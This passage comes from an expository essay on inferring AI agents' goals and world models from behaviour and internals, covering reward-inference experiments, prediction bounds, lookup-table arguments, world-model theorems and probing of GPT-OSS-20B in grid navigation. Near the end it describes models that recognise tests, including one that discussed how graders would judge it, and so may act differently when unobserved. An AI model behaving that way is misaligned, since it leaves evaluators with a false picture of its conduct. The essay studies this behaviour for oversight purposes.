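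Suppose there are 100 states, each with its own reward, and the observer can decide where every action leads. The observer first pairs off the states and lets the agent choose, in each state, between staying and moving to the paired state. The choice shows which of the two the agent prefers. The observer can test all 50 pairs in one environment, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. Seven experiments are enough to find the best state, and seven more are enough to find the worst.

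The observer then gives the worst state a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. In each of the other states, the agent can stay or take a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. If it stays when the gamble has a 50% chance of leading to the best state, its current state is worth at least 0.5. If it takes the gamble when the chance is 75%, its current state is worth at most 0.75. Every experiment halves the remaining range for each of the 98 states at once, so after seven the observer knows the whole reward function to within 0.01. The method takes 21 experiments in total, and doubling the number of states would add only two.

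The assumptions are very strong. The agent must always act optimally, its reward must stay the same while the observer rearranges the world, and the observer must see what it would do in every state. Arghal and colleagues also list perfect generalisation to new environments among the conditions, and think language model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions. Amin and Singh also attach rewards to states, not to the moves between them. Without this restriction, no set of experiments with the same discount factor could remove the ambiguity from potential shaping.

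Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic. They also studied an observer who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of 1,300 methods misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

An observer can learn more from several mazes because walls can force the agent to choose. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest route to square x. It might care only about x, or it might also like square y, but less. The observer then adds walls that put x 11 steps away and y 4 steps away. If the agent goes to y and stays there, it must value y too. With a discount factor of 0.8, the seven extra steps reduce the value of x to 0.8⁷, or 21%, so y must be worth at least about a fifth as much as x.

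Amin and Singh propose choosing each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible even if its result is the least informative one. They prove that this rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible plan.

### Predicting behaviour in an untested environment

Some experiments would be too dangerous to run, such as testing a medical AI on patients to see how it behaves under new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt calculate what an observer can infer about an agent's behaviour in a new environment from its behaviour in the old one. They start with a known utility and ask what the agent might believe, whereas Amin and Singh assume that the agent understands each environment and try to find its reward.

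They assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs match the observed environment. For every action it could take, it assigns each result the same probability that the observer finds in the data. This may be reasonable for a system that learned by reinforcement in that environment. But the data don't determine what the agent thinks would happen if someone changed how the environment works.

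In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, d = 0 and d = 1, and tries to help as many patients as possible. It knows that blood pressure, recorded as 0 or 1, also affects the results. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can see which type a patient belongs to. Doctors then consider using the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table gives the result of treatment 0 followed by that of treatment 1, according to two world models the AI might have:

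| Type | Usual blood pressure | Results at the usual pressure, both models | Pressure fixed at 1, model A | Pressure fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Fails, works | Fails, works | Fails, works |
| 2 | 0 | Fails, works | Fails, fails | Works, fails |
| 3 | 0 | Works, fails | Fails, works | Works, fails |
| 4 | 1 | Works, works | Works, works | Works, works |
| 5 | 0 | Fails, fails | Fails, works | Works, fails |
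| Share of patients helped | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models fit the original data perfectly, and under both the AI should choose treatment 1 for the original patients. Once the second drug fixes blood pressure at 1, an AI with model A should still choose treatment 1, but an AI with model B should switch to treatment 0. The models differ only in types 2, 3 and 5. These patients normally have a blood pressure of 0, so the data don't show how they respond to treatment when their blood pressure is 1.

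An observer can rule out an action only if some other action is better under every model that fits the data. In this example, the smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is

p × (a − b) − (1 − p),

where p is the share of patients whose blood pressure is already 1, and a and b are the success rates of treatments 1 and 0 among them. The last term allows for the worst case, in which treatment 0 works and treatment 1 fails for everyone else. Here p is 0.4, a is 1 and b is 0.5, so the minimum is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.4. Swapping the treatments gives 0.4 × (−0.5) − 0.6 = −0.8. Since neither number is above zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment. With the same success rates, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two-thirds of patients already had a blood pressure of 1.

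Bellot and colleagues prove that this kind of bound is exact. Whenever the inequality fails, there are two models that fit the data but imply different best actions. If the AI reliably detects only differences in utility above some threshold, the minimum must exceed that threshold instead of zero. Small errors in the AI's beliefs also widen the range. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the AI's probabilities to differ from the real ones by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, the minimums fell to about −0.55 and −0.88.

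Data from more environments tighten the bounds, provided that the AI's beliefs match those environments, because a model must fit all of them. Suppose a planned change would fix both blood pressure and heart rate at 1, and only 20% of patients already have both values. The original data leave the outcomes for the other 80% unknown. If an earlier trial fixed only heart rate at 1, and 70% of its patients had a blood pressure of 1, the outcomes are unknown for only 30%. If treatment 1 has a success rate of 1 among the 70% and treatment 0 has a rate of 0.5, treatment 1 is better overall by at least 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.05. The observer can therefore rule out treatment 0 without testing the full change.

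The observer also has to know what the change is. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of data from the original environment can rule out any action. The AI might believe, for example, that only patients of type 3 will have a blood pressure of 1. For those patients, treatment 1 is better by 1 point under model A, while treatment 0 is better by 1 point under model B.

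Partial information helps a little. Suppose the AI will treat older patients, and both it and the observer know that 90% of them have a blood pressure of 1, up from 40%. For those patients, the advantage of treatment 1 is at least 1 − (2 − 0.4 − 0.2)/0.9, or about −0.55. The corresponding bound for treatment 0 is still −1, the lowest value possible. These bounds aren't exact, so the AI may be more predictable than they suggest.

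Some aims depend on comparisons that the data can't contain. On one definition, an AI intends to be fair if, according to its own model, a person's results would have been the same had they belonged to another group. If 70% of the people in one group do well, the AI might believe that anywhere from 0% to 100% of that group would have done well in the other, so the change in their success rate could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. Such a range always includes zero, so an observer can never show from this behaviour that the AI means to be unfair, or that it is even close to fair.

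These calculations assume that the observer can see what the AI is trying to achieve. Suppose instead that the medical AI has its own standard of health, which is only correlated with the marker that doctors record. When the marker indicates health, the patient is also healthy by the AI's standard with a probability of at least 0.9. Of all patients, a share of 0.4 had a blood pressure of 1 and did well on treatment 1, and a share of 0.2 had a blood pressure of 1 and did well on treatment 0. With blood pressure fixed at 1, the minimum advantage of treatment 1 is then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64, and that of treatment 0 is 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82.

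The bound for treatment 1 was −0.4 when the observer knew the AI's goal. Most of the drop to −0.64 comes from the patients whom the marker counts as unhealthy, because the AI may consider some of them healthy. The missing 10% accounts for only 0.04 of the drop, since even perfect agreement on healthy patients would give −0.6. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, both bounds fall to −1.

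The observer doesn't need to know whether the correlation will hold in the new environment, because the bounds already allow for it to fail. In every CoinRun training level, reaching the end meant getting the coin, but this correlation broke down completely when the researchers moved the coin.

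## Deciding when to look inside

Examining a system's internal workings may help an observer choose between several goals or beliefs that fit everything it has done, when testing it in a new environment isn't safe. Shimi treated internal structure this way, as a means of working out a system's complete behaviour. How much an observer gains by looking inside depends on how much the behaviour already implies about the structure. In principle, behaviour may imply very little, since a large enough lookup table could reproduce anything a thinking system does.

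### A machine with every answer written down

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds sensible conversations by looking up its replies. Programmers list every series of sentences that someone could type within an hour, and keep the ones that read as conversations in which at least one party always makes sense. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had already thought of every clever reply it gave.

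Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He concluded that intelligence also depends on how a system processes information, though he would still count Martians as intelligent if they behaved like people but reasoned quite differently. The argument also applies to the mouse that looks up its moves in a table, since anyone who shares Block's intuition will deny that it wants cheese.

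But nobody could build the conversation machine. Block himself supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. Drew McDermott (2013) counted more carefully in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. He limited each remark to 500 characters, mostly using the 10,000 most common words, and still found about 3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks at each turn. Over 50 exchanges, the table needs more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ entries. Measured in cubic Planck lengths, an extremely small unit, the volume of the observable universe is only about 10¹⁸⁵.

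Even a modest task needs an enormous lookup table. Suppose a system has to find a route to a goal on a 7 by 7 grid. There are 49 × 48 ways to place the system and the goal, and each of the other 47 squares can be open or a wall, so the table needs 49 × 48 × 2⁴⁷ entries, or about 3 × 10¹⁷. A 15 by 15 grid needs about 7 × 10⁷¹. Even if only one in a million of those larger grids had a route to the goal, the table would still need more than 10⁶⁵ entries, while a short search program can solve all of those grids.

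Block replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, because the view he opposed was a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim. McDermott doubts that the machine is a counterexample. Suppose an automatic procedure converts a program that models a human mind into a table with the same replies. Nobody has thought up the replies in advance, and it is no longer obvious that the table lacks whatever intelligence the program had. *Behaviorism and psychologism* answers Block differently, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it isn't intelligent.

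Block's reply is fair when the question is what a word means. But an observer of real systems can rule out a lookup table if the system does well on randomly chosen large grids, because the table would be too large to store. Many other mechanisms remain possible. For example, the rule "keep to the left-hand wall" solves every maze without loops and uses no map, search or stored goal.

### From agent-like behaviour to agent-like structure

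Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. According to *Agent structure problem*, the question became better known after John Wentworth described his own version and offered a bounty for progress. Garrabrant didn't regard a giant lookup table as a direct counterexample, because an agent-like search might be the only way to produce one. He therefore allowed the architecture to be in the program, in its causal history or in whatever process brought the program to someone's attention. Kenton and colleagues similarly counted a thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. Including a system's origins protects the claim from such counterexamples, but makes it less useful to someone who wants to know what is inside the finished system.

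Alex Altair tried to state the question mathematically in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, after leading a small team on it in early 2024. By agent structure he means roughly a world model, a planning module and a representation of what the system values. He imagines running every policy from a large class in every environment from a varied set, then discarding the policies that perform badly. The environments have to be varied because a rule such as keeping to the left-hand wall could otherwise perform well enough to be kept. Giant lookup tables would also perform well enough, so he discards policies whose descriptions exceed a certain length.

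Altair expects the surviving policies to have more agent structure as the runs get longer, the required performance rises and the permitted length falls. He stops lowering the permitted length at that of a policy that really is an agent, because a ten-line program can't do well at much. Ideally, a theorem would then let someone calculate the least agent structure a model could have from its number of parameters, running time and performance.

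He doesn't call this a conjecture yet because most of the terms still lack definitions, especially "degree of agent structure". A theorem that always gave a minimum of zero would be true but worthless. He would find a disproof just as exciting as a proof, since it would show a policy that performs robustly without being built like an agent. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* offers a more specific conjecture about goals, that a system which appears to have a goal from a narrow range will represent that goal explicitly. Nobody has proved that either. Researchers have made much more progress on the world model.

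### Recovering a world model from a policy

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any system good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals has a policy from which an observer can reconstruct how its environment works. The system takes a goal as an input, as a robot takes an instruction. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, where the system can see the current state and get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

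The method offers the system bets on its own environment. Suppose a robot mouse is in the slippery corridor, where trying to go right from cell 3 takes it to cell 4 with probability 0.9 and otherwise back to cell 2. The observer doesn't know this probability. The mouse starts in cell 1 and must try to go right from cell 3 ten times, walking back after each attempt. If its first move is left, it succeeds if at most r of the attempts reach cell 4, and if its first move is right, it succeeds if more than r do. The first move therefore shows which result the mouse is betting on.

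| r | Chance of at most r | Chance of more than r | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | Right |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | Right |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |

The observer repeats the offer with different values of r and sees the mouse switch sides between 8 and 9. An ideal mouse would switch there only if its chance of reaching cell 4 was between about 0.84 and 0.93. With 100 attempts, it would switch between 89 and 90, which narrows the range to between 0.894 and 0.904. By making similar offers for other cells and moves, the observer can work out the whole transition function without seeing the mouse complete any attempts.

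A real system makes mistakes, so Richens and colleagues assume only that it achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If p is the true chance of a transition and n is the greatest depth at which the assumption holds, the error in the reconstructed chance is at most

√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For p = 0.9 and a system that always achieves the best possible success rate, the bound is 0.13 at depth 11 and 0.04 at depth 101. For a system that achieves only half that rate, it is 0.06 at depth 101. So even a system that performs poorly must encode an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. However, the model can leave out rare events. If p is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times p, so the system's model may give the event a probability of zero.

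An agent's behaviour on one-step goals does not reveal the transition probabilities. If the mouse in cell 3 only has to be in cell 4 after its next move, it should go right whenever that gives it a better chance than going left, whether that chance is 0.9 or 0.2. Its choice shows which action is better but not how likely either is to succeed, whereas the ten attempts compare one action with known odds. Richens and colleagues prove that even an agent that pursues one-step goals perfectly need not have learned these probabilities, and that no procedure could extract them from its policy.

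They also tested the method on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. The environment had 20 states and five actions, and at every depth the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee put no useful limit on the error. The reconstruction was still accurate on average, and its error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth, as the theorem would suggest.

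Later work removed some of the theorem's restrictions. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends it to systems that see only part of their environment and to systems that choose at random, as long as the latter achieve more than half the best possible success rate. He also shows that a system needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) derives related results about memory and predictive state from good average performance, and stresses that the structure a system must have depends on the tasks people test it on.

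### What the theorem leaves out

In the world-model theorem, the observer supplies the goal in every query and infers the environment from the goal and the policy, so the theorem doesn't show that the system stores a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the environment and the policy. Someone who knows neither the system's goal nor its beliefs can't use either method to infer them. The theorem's method also needs a system that accepts instructions. A language model does, at least to some extent, but a mouse that only looks for cheese would ignore any other goal the observer gave it.

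The theorem also doesn't show how the system chooses its actions. The reconstruction uses only the policy, so it would work equally well on a giant table with the right entries. "Contains a world model" here means that the policy has all the information needed to simulate the environment. Richens and colleagues note that they have proved that this information exists, not that the system plans with it. In a neural network, the activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) determine the policy, so they must also contain this information in some form. People who look inside such a network therefore have good reason to expect a world model there, but the theorem doesn't show where it is or what form it takes.

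### Inside a model that finds its way through grids

Arghal and colleagues watched a language model move through grids, then looked inside it for a map and a plan. They used GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights OpenAI has published, on grids 7 to 15 squares wide that ranged from open floors to mazes without loops. The model chose a best move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It always chose a best move on open floors, but did so only 66.6% of the time in the mazes.

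The goal had seemed to explain the model's behaviour in the altered grids well, except that the model sometimes picked up a useless key. In one layout, one of two equally short routes passed such a key. The model collected it in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% when the grid had no key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress in games, but its moves alone don't show why the key attracts it.

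To read the map, they used *probes*, small classifiers trained to extract particular information from a network's activations. The probe took the activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor, or nothing (if it lay outside the grid). A probe with one hidden layer classified around 70% of the squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids. A simpler linear probe classified only 39.1% correctly on those grids, so the activations contain the information but not in a simple form.

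The decoded map is blurred. Depending on the size of the grid, the probe correctly labelled the goal's square in 83–99% of cases and the agent's in 72–100%, but it also put those labels on nearby squares. Its best guess for each position was on average less than two steps off, even on the largest grids. It was worse at locating walls. These results come from activations recorded before the model began to reason in words. The probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% by the end of the model's reasoning.

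If the model was acting on a faulty map, some of its mistakes may have been sensible moves towards where that map placed the goal. Arghal and colleagues tested this by calculating the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that inaccurate representations, not a lack of goal-directedness, account for a substantial share of the failures.

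That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the percentage suggests, because a mistaken move can match a faulty map by luck. If one of four moves is best on the real grid and a different one is best on the map, a random mistake will match the map a third of the time. In the mazes without loops, where only one move is ever best, 37.4% of mistakes matched the map, only slightly more than chance. The decoded maps also predicted the model's moves less accurately than the real grids did, at 82.5% compared with 87% on average. One would expect the opposite if the probe had recovered the map the model was using.

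Arghal and colleagues attribute the shortfall to treating an imprecise position as a single square. When they allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps explained more of the moves than the real grid did. But every extra position can make another move count as correct, so arbitrary extra positions would also have raised the share of moves explained.

A second kind of probe predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations. It predicted all ten at once, so that it couldn't build up a plausible route by continuing from earlier predictions. The best version got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. For longer sequences, the activations from before the reasoning were more informative. From these, the probe got the first five moves all correct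 in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

Random guessing is a low baseline for predicting a route, because routes often continue in a straight line. If a route were equally likely to start in any of four directions and kept its direction at 70% of later steps, the guess "right, five times" would be correct 0.25 × 0.7⁴ = 6% of the time. The results are therefore good evidence that the activations contain the next move, but only weak evidence that they contain a plan several moves long.

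Finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model uses the map their probes had found by replacing some of its activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choice of move changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the description of the grid or immediately before the move. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The researchers call these experiments preliminary and the causal link an open problem. They also ran the probes only on ordinary navigation, so the useless key remains unexplained.

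### Probing for the goal itself

The map probe can find the square labelled as the goal in the prompt, but this doesn't show that the model is trying to reach it. A system instructed to avoid the square would also need to represent its position. To detect pursuit, a probe needs examples of systems that pursue a goal and systems that don't, and somebody has to decide which group each system belongs to.

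In 2024 Xu and Rivera based that decision on how a model had been trained. They reasoned that a system rewarded in only a few states has to look further ahead than one rewarded everywhere. To create a similar contrast in language models, they trained copies of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each solution, and others from one or ten tokens chosen at random. They then trained a classifier to tell from a copy's activations which kind of training it had received.

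The classifier also worked on copies trained on a different set of problems. It rated the one-token copies as most sparsely trained, the ten-token copies next and the others last, although it had been trained on only two of the three kinds. So training left a detectable trace in the copies, but the classifier detects goal-directedness only if one accepts the definition used to label its training data. Learning from one token in a solution doesn't obviously require more foresight than learning from all of them, so the trace may have nothing to do with goals.

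Rajcic and Søgaard make this objection more generally. A probe can be trained on examples without defining the goal, but without exact criteria nobody can check whether it has learned the right thing. Someone examining a mouse's internals still has to decide what would count as wanting cheese rather than only mozzarella. They also argue that part of a goal may lie in the world outside the system. A mouse might learn to look for cheese, and reliably find it, while representing only something yellow, so a probe for "cheese" would find nothing.

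Rajcic and Søgaard's third objection is that different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that networks don't directly encode their goals.

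The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that raw weights are a bad place to look. Multiplying a number by 2 and then by 3 has the same effect as multiplying it by 1 and then by 6, and the layers of a network can split a computation just as arbitrarily. Someone could probably have identified the task by running each network on examples from both tasks and seeing which it got right. The result also has little bearing on probing the activations of one particular network, as Arghal and colleagues did, because such a probe doesn't have to work on any other network. But it counts against hopes for a universal goal detector, trained on some systems and applied to others.

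### Signs that behaviour has stopped helping

Inspection is difficult and its results are hard to interpret, so an observer should first check whether any easy test of behaviour remains. In the case of the useless key, someone could replace the key with an unfamiliar object that does the same job, or tell the model that no door is locked. If replacing the key stopped the detours, the likely cause would be the key's association with games. If the detours stopped only when the model was told about the doors, it had probably misunderstood its task.

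An observer can learn little more from behaviour once the remaining explanations predict the same actions in every environment the observer can safely run. The observer can sometimes establish this in advance by using the prediction bounds of Bellot and colleagues, which show when a record of behaviour can't rule out any action in a new setting. The medical AI with two world models is an example. If doctors can't try the second drug on patients, how the AI represents blood pressure may be the only evidence that could distinguish the models.

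Signs that a system can recognise a test are more serious. They include transcripts in which a model discusses how graders will judge it, as one model studied by Højmark and colleagues did, and results that change when the experimenter alters only details that suggest someone is watching. Once these signs appear, the tests show what the system does when it believes it is being tested, and it may behave quite differently elsewhere. Running more tests could even mislead the observer, because a long record of good behaviour looks reassuring. The observer needs a way to tell from the system's internals whether it is treating a situation as a test.

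A third sign is that the observer keeps having to revise the explanation. If the observer attributes one failure to a false belief, the next to a lack of skill and another to a distraction, the goal no longer predicts anything, and the observer can keep it only by changing other parts of the explanation after each surprise. Evidence about what the system believed at the time would limit these changes. The decoded maps were an attempt to provide such evidence.

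Looking inside a model settles such a question only if the finding leads to a prediction that could fail. Suppose a probe suggested that GPT-OSS-20B mistook the useless key for one it needed. Removing that information from its activations should then stop the detours without impairing its ability to reach the goal. If the model still went for the key, the observer would have no reason to prefer the probe's explanation to the others consistent with the behaviour.
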